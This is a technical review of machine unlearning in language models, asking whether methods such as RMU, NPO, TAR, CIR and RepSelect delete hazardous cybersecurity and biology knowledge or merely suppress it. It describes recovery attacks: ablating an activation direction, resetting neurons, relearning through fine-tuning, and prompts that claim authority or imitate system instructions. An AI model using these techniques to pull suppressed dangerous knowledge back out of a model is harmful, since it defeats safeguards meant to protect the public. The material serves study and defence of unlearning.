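The other nine models had not necessarily lost the knowledge. Random ranking would put the right answer first about a quarter of the time, so a model can fall short of "most", meaning more than half, and still retain much of it. Models treated with the methods K-FADE and CUT ranked the right answer first on only 32 to 47 per cent of questions, but 新智元 reports that the share rose to between 72 and 84 per cent when the researchers removed a single direction from the activations.

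This is strong evidence of suppression because removing a direction adds no information about cybersecurity. One direction also couldn't contain the separate answers to hundreds of questions. The answers must have come from the rest of the network, where they had remained after the unlearning.

### Noise triggered by the topic

The unlearning methods with the best scores on the standard test seem to work like a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a certain cue appears. Here the cue is text about cybersecurity. According to Infobae, some neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on such text after unlearning but stayed weakly active on other text. These neurons add noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer.

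A large added vector can hide knowledge without changing any stored fact. Transformers rescale the running activation before each component processes it. Suppose the part that carries the answer has length 1, and the new neurons add a vector of length 9 at right angles to it. After the total is rescaled to length 1, the answer's part has a length of only about 0.11, so later layers receive mostly noise. Removing the added vector before the rescaling restores the answer's part to full strength.

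RMU's forget loss, with its single random target vector, directly rewards something similar. A commenter on the LessWrong post *distillation robustifies unlearning* had already described RMU as roughly a rule that produces noise when text looks harmful and otherwise leaves the model unchanged.

Such a rule also does well on a retain–forget curve, because it leaves ordinary text almost untouched and lowers the score on everything that looks like the target. Real removal might do worse on both measures. According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap think a method that truly erased the dangerous information might not score well on current tests, because that information may be connected to other subjects.

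WMDP's design probably adds to this advantage. Developers train a model to forget a set of texts and then test it with separate questions, some of which may concern facts that the texts don't contain. If a method deleted only the facts in the texts, the model could still answer those questions, but a method that recognises the topic can lower the score on every question. Shone and Dunlap doubt that a trained model can fully forget cybersecurity knowledge that was not in the forget set.

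### Answers suppressed near the output

Models trained with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR (a method designed to survive later fine-tuning) seemed instead to compute the right answer in the middle layers and suppress it near the end. For example, if the right answer's score is 3 points above that of the only alternative by the middle of the network, its probability is 0.95. If the last few layers then subtract 5 points, the probability falls to 0.12, even though every earlier step works as it did before.

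This is a natural result of a loss that depends only on the probability of the answer. Gradient descent can lower that probability by changing any step of the calculation, and a change near the output doesn't require finding where the model stores each fact.

The suppression also caused damage beyond cybersecurity, because it amplified some neurons that were already active on every kind of text. 新智元 reports that these neurons became 3 to 50 times more active, and several hundred times more active with TAR. This may partly explain why methods that lower answer probabilities did worse than RMU in earlier comparisons on WMDP.

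Shone and Dunlap also tested whether the changed neurons were responsible for the lost answers. The models have about 460,000 neurons each. In several of them, resetting a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. Infobae adds that resetting randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

The reset used information from the original model, but it probably restored access to facts the model still held, rather than the facts themselves. Shone and Dunlap found in the first part of their study that facts are spread over many neurons. A few dozen neurons could easily turn access to a large body of cybersecurity knowledge on or off, but they probably could not store it. The experiment is useful for diagnosis but has little value as an attack, since anyone able to copy the settings from the original model could just use that model.

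Late suppression may help to explain why, in tests on WMDP, fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the removed topic could completely undo unlearning and restore the original score. Examples with no hazardous content can't teach a model the missing facts. But if unlearning has made a set of neurons far too active on every kind of text, training on almost any ordinary text will tend to reduce their activity. Noise that appears only with the target topic depends on a few unusually strong connections, and the likely explanation in that case is that small changes to shared weights disturb them.

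### Recovering answers through prompts

Ordinary chatbot users can't retrain the model or reset its neurons. In Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a team from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested what users might recover by changing the question and using strategic prompts. The team used facts about invented authors from the TOFU benchmark, so the recovered facts were harmless.

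A Microsoft study, reported by 何 (2026) in *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成*, tested four unlearning methods that fine-tune the weights (NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO) and two that work through the prompt (SPUL and ICUL). The fine-tuning methods maintained forget quality better when there was a lot to remove. Yet adversarial prompts still recovered the target facts from the fine-tuned models in 72.8 to 84.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 87.5 per cent for the same kind of attack on the model before any unlearning. Unlearning therefore blocked only about 4 to 17 per cent of the recoveries that were possible before.

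Prompts that claimed authority or imitated system instructions succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time on average. Multiple-choice prompts, the format usually used to measure WMDP scores, revealed the least in this study, with success rates of 45 to 70 per cent.

In seven languages other than English, only 33 of 1,116 attempts (about 3 per cent) recovered a fact. The model learned about the authors in English and may have been poor at recalling them in other languages even before unlearning, so the low rate does not show that unlearning works better in those languages. The useful comparison is with the original model in the same languages.

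The main result also needs a comparison with a model that never learned about the invented authors. The original model provides a measure of how often the prompts recover a fact that is certainly there, and this second comparison would measure how often they succeed by luck or by giving away part of the answer. But luck is an implausible explanation for success rates above 70 per cent on open-ended questions about invented people.

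Other evidence on prompts is less discouraging. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tested eight methods on three families of models. ELM was vulnerable to certain prompts, one of which brought accuracy back to 57.3 per cent, but RMU and TAR held up well. The study also compared the accuracy of the models' answers with the accuracy implied by their logits, the scores they compute for each possible answer. The two were strongly correlated, so the researchers thought it unlikely that changes in answer format alone were hiding the models' knowledge.

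That conclusion seems hard to reconcile with the audit by Shone and Dunlap, in which TAR had apparently left the knowledge in place. The two studies may measure different things. A change late in the network can keep an answer from appearing under every prompt anyone has tried, even though the earlier layers may still compute it. If unlearning had disrupted the model's ability to match a letter to the right text, scores for the option letters would also fall along with the answers. Shone and Dunlap avoided this problem by comparing the answer texts instead of the letters.

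RMU's results also differ between the two prompt studies, but the Microsoft team tested it on TOFU, where RMU probably has difficulty separating the texts to be forgotten from those to be retained.

### Reading an answer from the activations

A linear probe offers another way to look for knowledge that a model doesn't show. It is a simple classifier that takes an activation h and computes

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

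where researchers fit the vector w and the number b to labelled examples. If the probe can tell true statements from false ones on new examples, the activations contain information about the difference, even if the model's answers don't.

*Suppression is not Deletion* applies this idea to models that write computer code. Software libraries regularly replace old commands with new ones, and developers use unlearning to stop models from suggesting the old ones. The study tested four common methods on models with about 7 billion weights, using six kinds of test ranging from direct prompts to probes on every layer. After unlearning, the probes could still distinguish the old commands from the new ones.

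A successful probe is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than a recovered answer. A developer who wants a model to avoid an old command may even want it to recognise the command as old. And because researchers train the probe, it may detect a property that correlates with the answer, such as a naming style. The evidence is stronger when the probe does much better on the unlearned model than on a comparison model that never learned the material.

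### Could the tests be adding the knowledge?

Probes are one case of a general objection in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), which argues that many tests put new information into the model, making it hard to separate what the model already knew from what the test taught it. Retraining on removed facts does this, and a prompt with worked examples or hints may too.

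Deeb and Roger answer much of the objection by scoring only facts that the retraining doesn't reveal. But retraining might still teach a model how to handle a certain style of question, or improve its guesses by making it pay attention to the options. Researchers can measure these effects by giving the same retraining to a model that never learned the topic.

Suppose that retraining raises an unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out questions from 27 to 55 per cent, and raises the accuracy of a model never trained on the material from 26 to 31 per cent. About 5 points of the 28-point gain may then come from the retraining, and the other 23 are evidence of surviving knowledge. The subtraction is approximate, since a model that knows more may also learn a question format faster. The comparison also requires a model never trained on the material, which is far easier to produce for invented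 facts than for hazardous knowledge.

The objection is weaker against the experiments by Shone and Dunlap, because comparing the probabilities of four answers involves no training, and removing one direction takes something out of the calculation without adding anything.

### What a ranking can't show

The same 2025 paper also criticises multiple-choice accuracy for relying on spurious correlations and ignoring the many ways people use models. This criticism also applies to the audit's main figure. A model could give the right answer's text a probability of 0.000004 and each wrong answer 0.000001. The right answer would rank first, but the model would almost never write it. Some right answers may also rank first because they sound more plausible or use more familiar words, which would help even a model with no knowledge of cybersecurity. Counting only the questions the original model got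 right doesn't exclude these easy questions, and may even make them more common.

The figure of 14 out of 23 is good evidence that traces of the right answers remain, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the models are. Infobae notes that the study didn't test whether any of them could help someone carry out a cyberattack. An attack takes several steps that have to work together, and planning them is much harder than recognising the right option in a list.

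As Inc. Russia points out, the audit's results concern particular models and the methods applied to them, so they don't show that removing knowledge from a trained model is impossible. The audit also covers only one subject, and the researchers tested public research models, not the commercial systems most people use.

### When suppression may be enough

Some developers might argue that hiding knowledge is enough when they run the model on their own computers and users can only send it prompts. Knowledge that never reaches the output then does little harm, and the developer can also filter requests, watch for repeated attempts and shut down accounts. *Deep Ignorance*, a post from EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, says that suppressing knowledge after training is plausibly effective only if users can access the model only through interfaces that the developer monitors.

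Even when people can use a model only through an interface, the suppression has to withstand their prompts, and the Microsoft results suggest that common methods can fail at this. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the interface, so these companies would need to run relearning tests before relying on suppression. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't monitor what people do with them, so suppressing knowledge gives very little protection, even if the model scores low on tests of that knowledge.

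A company that has trained a model on internal documents may later have to delete trade secrets, personal data or material whose licence has expired, as Inc. Russia points out. A change in the model's behaviour does not confirm that the information is gone. If the company must delete the stored information itself, suppressing it may not be enough, even if no user ever sees it again.

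## Does knowing where something is stored help to change it?

If unlearning often leaves knowledge in the weights, an obvious remedy is to find the weights that hold it and change only those. This should remove the target for good, and leaving the other weights unchanged should preserve everything else. Many editing and unlearning methods therefore start with localisation. They score layers, neurons or single weights by how much they seem to contribute to the target, then update only the highest scorers.

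The plan assumes that localisation finds the right weights and that changing them works better than changing others. Even if both assumptions hold, other knowledge may depend on the same weights. Wybitul and colleagues therefore treat where knowledge is stored and how entangled it is with other knowledge as separate influences on how hard it is to unlearn.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

ROME usually edits a layer chosen from causal tracing results averaged over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested whether tracing can also identify the best layer to edit for each individual fact. If it can, a fact whose tracing effect is strongest in layer 17 should be best edited in that layer.

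The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced where each one appeared to be stored, and used ROME to edit it at nine different layers. They scored each edit by the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly less well on facts with stronger tracing results at that layer (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

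The result is a little less striking because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers got the same result with paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, with GPT-2 XL and with other editing methods. They also tried erasing facts instead of replacing them, a task where knowing the location seems most likely to help. Across all these goals and methods, tracing explained at most a further 3.2 per cent of the variation.

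They suggest this is because a transformer builds up information about a subject over many layers, and an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact during the calculation, but this doesn't determine which weights an editor should change.

### Forgetting from the right and the wrong neurons

Causal tracing might simply be a poor way to find knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared three other localisation methods with choosing neurons at random, using two models trained on TOFU's invented authors. Each method ranked neurons by their relevance to the 10 per cent of those authors that the models were meant to forget. The team then applied NPO, changing only the stored vector that each of the top 10 per cent of neurons adds to the running activation. They scored the results by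 the area under the retain–forget curve, where higher is better.

| Model | Three localisation methods | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.491 to 0.525 | 0.529 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.508 to 0.542 | 0.582 |

Random choice did best on both models. To test whether perfect localisation would have done better, the team built models in which they knew where the knowledge was stored. They first trained a model on the authors it should keep, using all the weights. Then they trained it on the other authors while letting only a randomly chosen 10 per cent of the neurons' vectors change, so everything it learned about those authors had to be stored there. Finally, they unlearned these authors in two ways, by changing only those vectors or by changing only an equal number of others.

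Targeting the right neurons rather than the wrong ones made almost no difference. Across four unlearning methods and two models, the average scores differed by at most 0.007, and no difference was statistically significant. Five runs per setting were enough to detect a large benefit, but possibly not a small one.

An edit can suppress a fact by changing neurons that don't store it. Suppose a model learns a fact by adding a vector d to neuron A's output vector. A question that gives A an activation of 2 then adds 2d to the layer's output. If the same question gives neuron B an activation of 1, subtracting 2d from B's output vector cancels the fact's effect exactly, although A still stores the fact. But a reworded question might give A an activation of 2 and B only 0.5, in which case the edit would cancel only half of the effect.

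Lee and colleagues saw something similar in a real model. They trained the wrong neurons to reproduce, layer by layer, the feed-forward outputs of a model that had never learned about the forgotten authors. These neurons matched those outputs about as closely as the right neurons did. But the experiments mainly measured how well a model reproduced its training answers and how closely it resembled the retrained model. They included no relearning test, which might have distinguished cancelling a fact from deleting it. Planting knowledge in a tenth of the neurons is also artificial, since ordinary training can change every weight.

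### Changing the step that looks facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, report much better results when they choose which weights to change by their role in the calculation. They build on earlier research that divides the recall of a fact into stages. When a model reads an athlete's name, certain feed-forward components look up facts about the athlete, including the sport, and add them to the activation. Later components extract the sport when it is needed to answer a question.

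Causal tracing measures each component's effect on the final answer, so it tends to pick out the extraction stage. If an edit changes only that stage, the model still looks up the old fact and may give it in response to a different kind of question.

To find the lookup stage, the team trained linear probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. They chose the feed-forward components in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only these components to assign the wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes, and compared the results with fine-tuning components chosen by causal tracing, components chosen at random, and the whole model. Every method except whole-model fine-tuning could change the same number of weights.

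The edits to the lookup stage carried over better to multiple-choice questions, producing the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than the other edits did. To test relearning, the team retrained each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited by causal tracing recovered as much as 63 per cent of the forgotten information, while those edited at the lookup stage recovered about 20 per cent. Probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited by causal tracing.

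The advantage was smaller or absent in other tasks. When the team edited the model to say that every player of one sport played golf, most choices of which weights to edit worked about equally well. On CounterFact, edits to the lookup stage held up better under rewording and multiple-choice questions, but the relearning test recovered almost nothing from any model, so it couldn't distinguish between the methods. The clearest evidence therefore comes from facts with only three possible answers, which are unusually easy to trace through a network.

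These findings are compatible with the negative ones. Guo and colleagues also found that causal tracing often did no better than updating the whole model. The neurons in the experiment by Lee and colleagues were scattered at random and had no common role, whereas later components depend on the output of the lookup stage. The studies also measured different things. A change almost anywhere can cancel an old answer to a familiar question, but the old answer may return when someone rewords the question or retrains the model. So location could matter little for changing an answer but much more for making the change last.

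In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified vectors in the weights of two open models, each encoding a concept, by looking at which words each vector makes more likely. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors. Deleting the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made adversarial prompts less effective.

Better localisation may also be possible. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, 2025) describes a method that finds the weights most critical to the unwanted examples and fine-tunes only those weights on the data to be kept, which gave better trade-offs than earlier methods. But a location can go out of date during training, because the update may change which components matter. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found that gradient-based localisation methods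 were better at predicting which components would matter afterwards.

### Planting personal data in known weights

Localisation is hard to evaluate in an ordinary model because nobody knows where the knowledge is. Comparing localisation methods shows only whether they agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing where the knowledge would be stored before the model learned it.

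They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's data change only its own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights. Ordinary text could change all the eligible weights. Three groups formed the forget set and the other three the retain set, so the two sets of details were stored in different weights.

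After unlearning, the team ranked every weight either by how much it had changed or by how far the change had reversed what the model learned about these people. The localisation score is the probability that a random weight from the forget groups ranks above a random weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For each method, the team used whichever ranking gave it the higher score.

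The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model. "Oracle" is GradDiff with updates allowed only in the correct weights. The last two columns give the percentage of tokens in the original answers that the model still predicted correctly.

| Method | Localisation score | Forgotten addresses | Retained details |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 |
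| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 |

AlphaEdit and MemFlex both choose which parts of the model to edit, yet they did no better than chance at finding the right weights. AlphaEdit also couldn't separate the two sets of people because questions in the same format produced overlapping activations, so stronger settings damaged both sets almost equally. SimNPO removed most of the addresses without finding the right weights, but it lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of detail. The oracle's score never changed by more than 1.5 points.

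The team then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and counted how many of the forgotten people's details came back in 200 attempts each. For email addresses, the oracle leaked the least, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex usually leaked a lot. But for phone numbers and driving licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle.

Current methods would probably localise knowledge better in an ordinary model than these scores suggest. The planted weights are scattered at random, so a method that picks whole layers or components can't isolate them, whereas ordinary training might store knowledge in larger units. The oracle's success is also hard to interpret, because it could change only about 15 per cent of the eligible weights, and limiting an update this much may prevent damage wherever the weights are. Boglioni and colleagues did not test an equally large set of wrong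 weights. When Lee and colleagues made that comparison, they found no advantage for the right weights. A relearning test on both sets would help to settle whether precise localisation produces deeper forgetting.

### Removing memorised text by curvature

Localisation can also target a kind of storage instead of a particular subject. In 2025, researchers at Goodfire tried this on passages that models recite word for word. They used the curvature of the loss, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction from their trained values. This curvature is closely related to the Fisher information used in elastic weight consolidation.

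A direction that serves a general purpose has high average curvature, because moving along it makes predictions worse on nearly every text. The average is low for a direction that serves one memorised passage, because moving along it greatly affects predictions on that passage but hardly affects them on others. For example, if the curvature is 50 on one text in 10,000 and zero on the rest, the average is 0.005. The average for a direction with a curvature of 1 on every text is 200 times as high.

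The researchers removed the low-curvature parts of the weight matrices without having to list the passages they wanted to remove. The models recited much less text and largely kept their ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a passage in the prompt. However, they became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts from memory. These abilities also seem to depend on narrow directions, so removing rarely used directions to reduce recitation can damage them too.

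### Switching features off

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to locate knowledge, by looking for features in the activations instead of particular weights. An encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature strengths z, and a decoder R rebuilds the activation from the list. Training minimises

‖h − R(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second adds up the sizes of the strengths, which encourages the encoder to leave most of them at zero. Each feature j has its own direction dⱼ in the decoder, so researchers can switch the feature off by subtracting its contribution:

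h' = h − zⱼdⱼ

If a feature represents viruses, switching it off should remove the virus content from the activation and leave the rest. Farrell, Lau and Conmy tested this in 2024 on WMDP's biology questions, using two small Gemma models from Google. Switching features off was ineffective, so they had to make the strengths negative, which subtracts far more than the feature contributed. For example, changing a strength from 2 to −20 subtracts 22dⱼ, of which only 2dⱼ was originally in the activation.

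Changing a single feature removed some of the biology answers and did little harm to other subjects. Removing several topics required changing several features at once, and the side effects were as large as RMU's or larger. The need for negative strengths suggests that the method worked partly by disrupting the activation, much as RMU does, and not just by removing knowledge from it.

Later work tried to make the intervention more selective or more permanent. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) changes features only under certain conditions, and *CRISP* (2025) aims for a change that doesn't have to be applied each time the model runs.

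Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, use sparse autoencoder features only to detect the topic. Their method, ARIA, does not change the model's weights or activations. As the model writes, ARIA records how often each feature has been active, its highest strength so far, and its highest strength in the first 64 tokens. A linear classifier combines these numbers into a score. If the score passes a threshold, the system replaces the answer with "I don't know". Otherwise, the model continues its answer.

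Side effects then come only from false alarms. If the detector fires on 1 per cent of harmless cases, the average damage is at most 1 per cent of the worst possible damage. If it misses 3 per cent of the forbidden cases, the average leak is at most 3 per cent of the worst possible leak, as long as the replacement answer reveals nothing. These limits apply to questions like those in the test data, and unusual questions may produce more errors.

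On two models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, ARIA greatly reduced accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and kept MMLU scores within 1 per cent of the original. The team's three attacks changed the amount of forgetting by less than 1 per cent. Some of the remaining false alarms seemed to come from the style of the answers in the training data rather than from the forbidden knowledge.

ARIA therefore addresses the side effects that Farrell and colleagues found, but it only suppresses the knowledge. Anyone with a copy of the model can run the model without the detector.

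### What activates a feature and what it does

Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it, but the name may not indicate what changing the feature will do. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured this in Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics. The model's general knowledge stayed largely intact at moderate steering strengths, from −5 to 5 on the study's scale, but fell sharply beyond that range.

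Even moderate steering had unexpected effects. Moving a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10 per cent and its age bias score by 13 per cent. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9 per cent. Some features were more useful. Strengthening one for considering multiple perspectives reduced several kinds of bias without lowering accuracy on the bias test. The study covered 29 features out of millions. In preliminary tests, changing the prompt was about as precise as steering.

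A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) offers a partial explanation. Two features in a model both respond to the word "green" and make related words more likely. When someone asks for the colour of grass, suppressing one of them changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other has no effect. The second feature mostly feeds later features that produce colour codes for web pages, and suppressing it does change the answer when someone asks for the code for green.

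The researchers then tested whether these later connections help predict a feature's effect. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random ordering would average 0.5. Given only the texts that activate each feature, it scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the words that each feature directly promotes and its strongest later connections improved the score to 0.355. Even with all this information, a developer choosing a feature to switch off would often pick one that had no effect on the answer.

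## Can an update be aimed at what only the target uses?

Choosing which weights may change has had mixed results. A developer can instead let every weight change but limit the direction of the change, so that it mainly affects inputs that resemble the target. Null-space projection does this for single facts. Since 2025, several teams have tried something similar for whole topics, partly because they suspect that the damage unlearning does and the ease of reversing it have the same cause.

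### One cause for damage and easy reversal

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) compares the weight updates that would make Llama-3.2-1B forget different facts. The updates for "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of Spain is Madrid" had a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means they point in the same direction. By this measure, unlearning the Paris fact also unlearns the Madrid fact, about 84 per cent as strongly. The overlap with the update for the Paris fact in Portuguese was only 4 per cent, so unlearning the Paris fact in English could weaken the Madrid fact more than it weakens the Paris fact in Portuguese.

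A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by losing the fact, the meaning of "capital" or the habit of completing such sentences. Gradient descent partly weakens all three. Sondej and Yang conclude that common methods mostly alter representations that the forget set shares with the retain set, which harms the retained knowledge. The forgetting is also easy to undo, because retraining the model on related text repairs the shared representations and so restores the target knowledge.

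They tested this with 50 unlearning runs on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. In each run, they marked the point where the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1 per cent. Later retraining undid no more than the forgetting that came after this point. All the runs used variants of their method on one model, so the pattern may not hold for other methods.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, later measured more directly how much unlearning updates overlap with an attacker's changes. They found the few hundred directions along which one layer's activations vary most on hazardous biology text, then retrained Llama 3.1 8B on such text for 50 steps. Of the part of the weight change that lay in these directions, 34 per cent was in the 50 directions with the most variation. For the weight changes made by four common unlearning methods, the share was 33 to 41 per cent.

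### Removing the common part of an update

For one weight matrix, an unlearning step is

ΔW = −η Σ g aᵀ

The sum runs over the tokens in the forget set. For each token, a is the activation that enters the matrix and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. CIR cleans both vectors before multiplying them. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next such direction at right angles to the first, and so on. CIR removes the average direction and the top components v₁, v₂, … from each activation:

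a' = a − Σ (a·vᵢ)vᵢ

It treats g in the same way. The assumption is that a direction common to many texts is irrelevant to any particular fact.

Suppose a matrix has a single row w and gives an input x the score w·x, and a higher score makes the right answer more likely. Activations in the field vary mostly along the first axis, so the top component is (1, 0). The target fact has the activation (2, 1), and another fact in the same field has (2, 0).

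An ordinary update might subtract (2, 1) from w, which lowers the target's score by 5 and the other fact's by 4. If someone then retrains the model on the other fact, the smallest change that restores its score adds (2, 0) to w. This also raises the target's score by 4, undoing 80 per cent of the forgetting even though the target was not in the new training data.

Removing the top component from (2, 1) leaves (0, 1). Subtracting (0, 5) from w lowers the target's score by 5 without changing the other fact's score, so retraining on the other fact has nothing to repair. But this weight change is about 2.2 times as large as subtracting (2, 1), which also lowers the target's score by 5. It does more damage to any other input that uses the second axis, so the method depends on few inputs using it.

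CIR removes the average and 24 components from the activations, and the average and 36 components from the gradients, recalculating them after each pass through the data. Sondej and Yang combined it with a forget loss called MLP breaking, which pushes each feed-forward block's output until it is at right angles to the original.

They tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B and stopped when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 per cent. The baselines were allowed to raise it by 3 per cent. After retraining on related facts, the lasting drop in accuracy with CIR was 80 times as large as with the best baseline on WMDP's biology questions, and 30 times as large on cybersecurity. These ratios are less precise than they sound because the baseline's drop was so small. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 percentage points, so an 80-fold difference means the baseline's lasting drop was at most about one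 point.

### RepSelect

CIR has to store activations and gradients for every token. RepSelect, from June 2026, works on their combined product, the weight gradient G = Σ g aᵀ for the whole forget set. A singular value decomposition splits G into

G = Σ sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

where each vᵢ is an input direction, each uᵢ is an output direction, and the singular value sᵢ measures how strongly the gradient uses the pair. One decomposition thus provides common directions for both sides of the matrix.

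RepSelect weakens the top 512 directions instead of deleting them. It divides the part of the gradient along each direction by sᵢ/s_min, where sᵢ is that direction's singular value and s_min is the smallest of the 512. In the small example, suppose the singular values for the two axes are 10 and 1. The table shows how each treatment of the target's activation (2, 1) changes the effect of an update on the two facts.

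| Treatment | Vector used | Effect on target | Effect on other fact | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Divide by singular value | (0.2, 1) | 1.4 | 0.4 | 29% |
| Divide by its square | (0.02, 1) | 1.04 | 0.04 | 4% |
| Remove completely | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0% |

A model often doesn't show a dangerous behaviour by default, and an update calculated in that state may alter harmless representations instead. RepSelect therefore first trains a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set to bring out the unwanted behaviour, then calculates the gradient with the adapter in place. Leaving out this step made little difference for WMDP but reduced the benefit by 14 to 66 per cent on the other three datasets. The method updates the weights once, after one pass through the forget set, and a run takes 5 to 20 minutes.

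Sondej and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using five datasets: WMDP's biology questions, WMDP's cybersecurity questions, facts about ten famous people, replies that encourage cruelty to animals, and flattering replies. They compared it with GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate an adjusted version of its own outputs. Each method got 30 tuning trials and had to stay within the same small KL divergence from the original model on Wikipedia text.

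After retraining on related examples, the target answers were still less probable than in the original model. This drop was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best baseline, with a median of 10 times across the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The table shows the average probability per token, in per cent, that Llama gave to the right answer on the biology questions.

| Test | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
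|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Retrained on related hazardous facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| Retrained on ordinary biology text | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |

The tight limit on side effects doesn't explain the difference, since every baseline stayed above 11 per cent after retraining even when the team relaxed the limit thirtyfold. An attacker who knew how RepSelect works and copied its filtering recovered less than one who simply fine-tuned the model.

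The results for habits are weaker. Sondej and Yang had warned that habits would need a more elaborate method than CIR, because the representations behind a habit can be common across many texts. In one case, the per-token probability of the replies about animals was only 13 per cent below the original after retraining. Sondej and colleagues point out that such reductions compound, so a 50-token reply would keep only about 0.1 per cent of its original probability. But that figure is for one exact wording, and the model could still write a different reply that is just as cruel.

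General ability declined only slightly at the standard limit, where MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points. In a separate test with a range of limits, scores fell by about 1 to 2.6 points at the tighter limits and by over 20 points at the loosest. As a small but useful check on adjacent knowledge, the team also asked the unlearned Llama model to continue 57 ordinary biology passages. The overlap between its continuations and the real text fell only from 31.3 to 30.8 per cent. The team that designed the method made all of these measurements.

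### Does the target really have directions of its own?

In Sondej and colleagues' measurements on Llama, the most-used directions best distinguished hazardous text from ordinary biology text, in relative terms. The ten most-used directions accounted for 4.3 times as large a share of the variation in hazardous text as in ordinary biology text. For directions ranked around 300 to 400, the ratio was only 1.4. These results don't quite support the paper's description of the less-used directions as specific to the forget set.

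Each of the top ten directions accounted for about 0.45 per cent of the variation in ordinary biology text, compared with about 0.04 per cent for each of the lower-ranked ones. RepSelect may do little harm simply because it works in directions that ordinary text hardly uses, whether or not they belong to the target.

The team's later experiments point the same way. The version it now recommends finds the directions from the retain set and divides by the squared singular values. The mathematical argument for this version asks which update raises the loss on the forget set most for a given effect on retained text. The approximate answer is

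ΔW ∝ C_g⁻¹ G C_a⁻¹

where C_a and C_g measure how heavily retained text uses each direction on the input and output sides, and G is the gradient for forgetting. ROME makes the same correction on the input side when it multiplies a key by C⁻¹. In tests on facts about famous people in Qwen, the answer probability after retraining was 23.8 per cent with this version. It was 37.5 per cent with a version that also divides by the squares but finds the directions from the forget set. The headline results use the older version.

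### Changes that retraining doesn't reach

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar diagnosis in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They computed the principal components of Llama's activations on the forget set, then measured how far unlearning moved the activations along each component and how much of that movement retraining reversed. Unlearning moved the activations mostly along the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90 per cent of that movement. Retraining reversed much less of the movement along the minor components.

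In a simplified mathematical model of training, they derive the share that retraining recovers along component k:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

Here σₖ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If cT is 0.03, a component with a variance of 100 recovers 95 per cent of its change and one with a variance of 1 recovers 3 per cent. The formula assumes that the attacker's data vary along the same dominant components as the forget set. It also implies that minor components recover eventually, though the team argues that the gradients for these components tend to cancel across examples.

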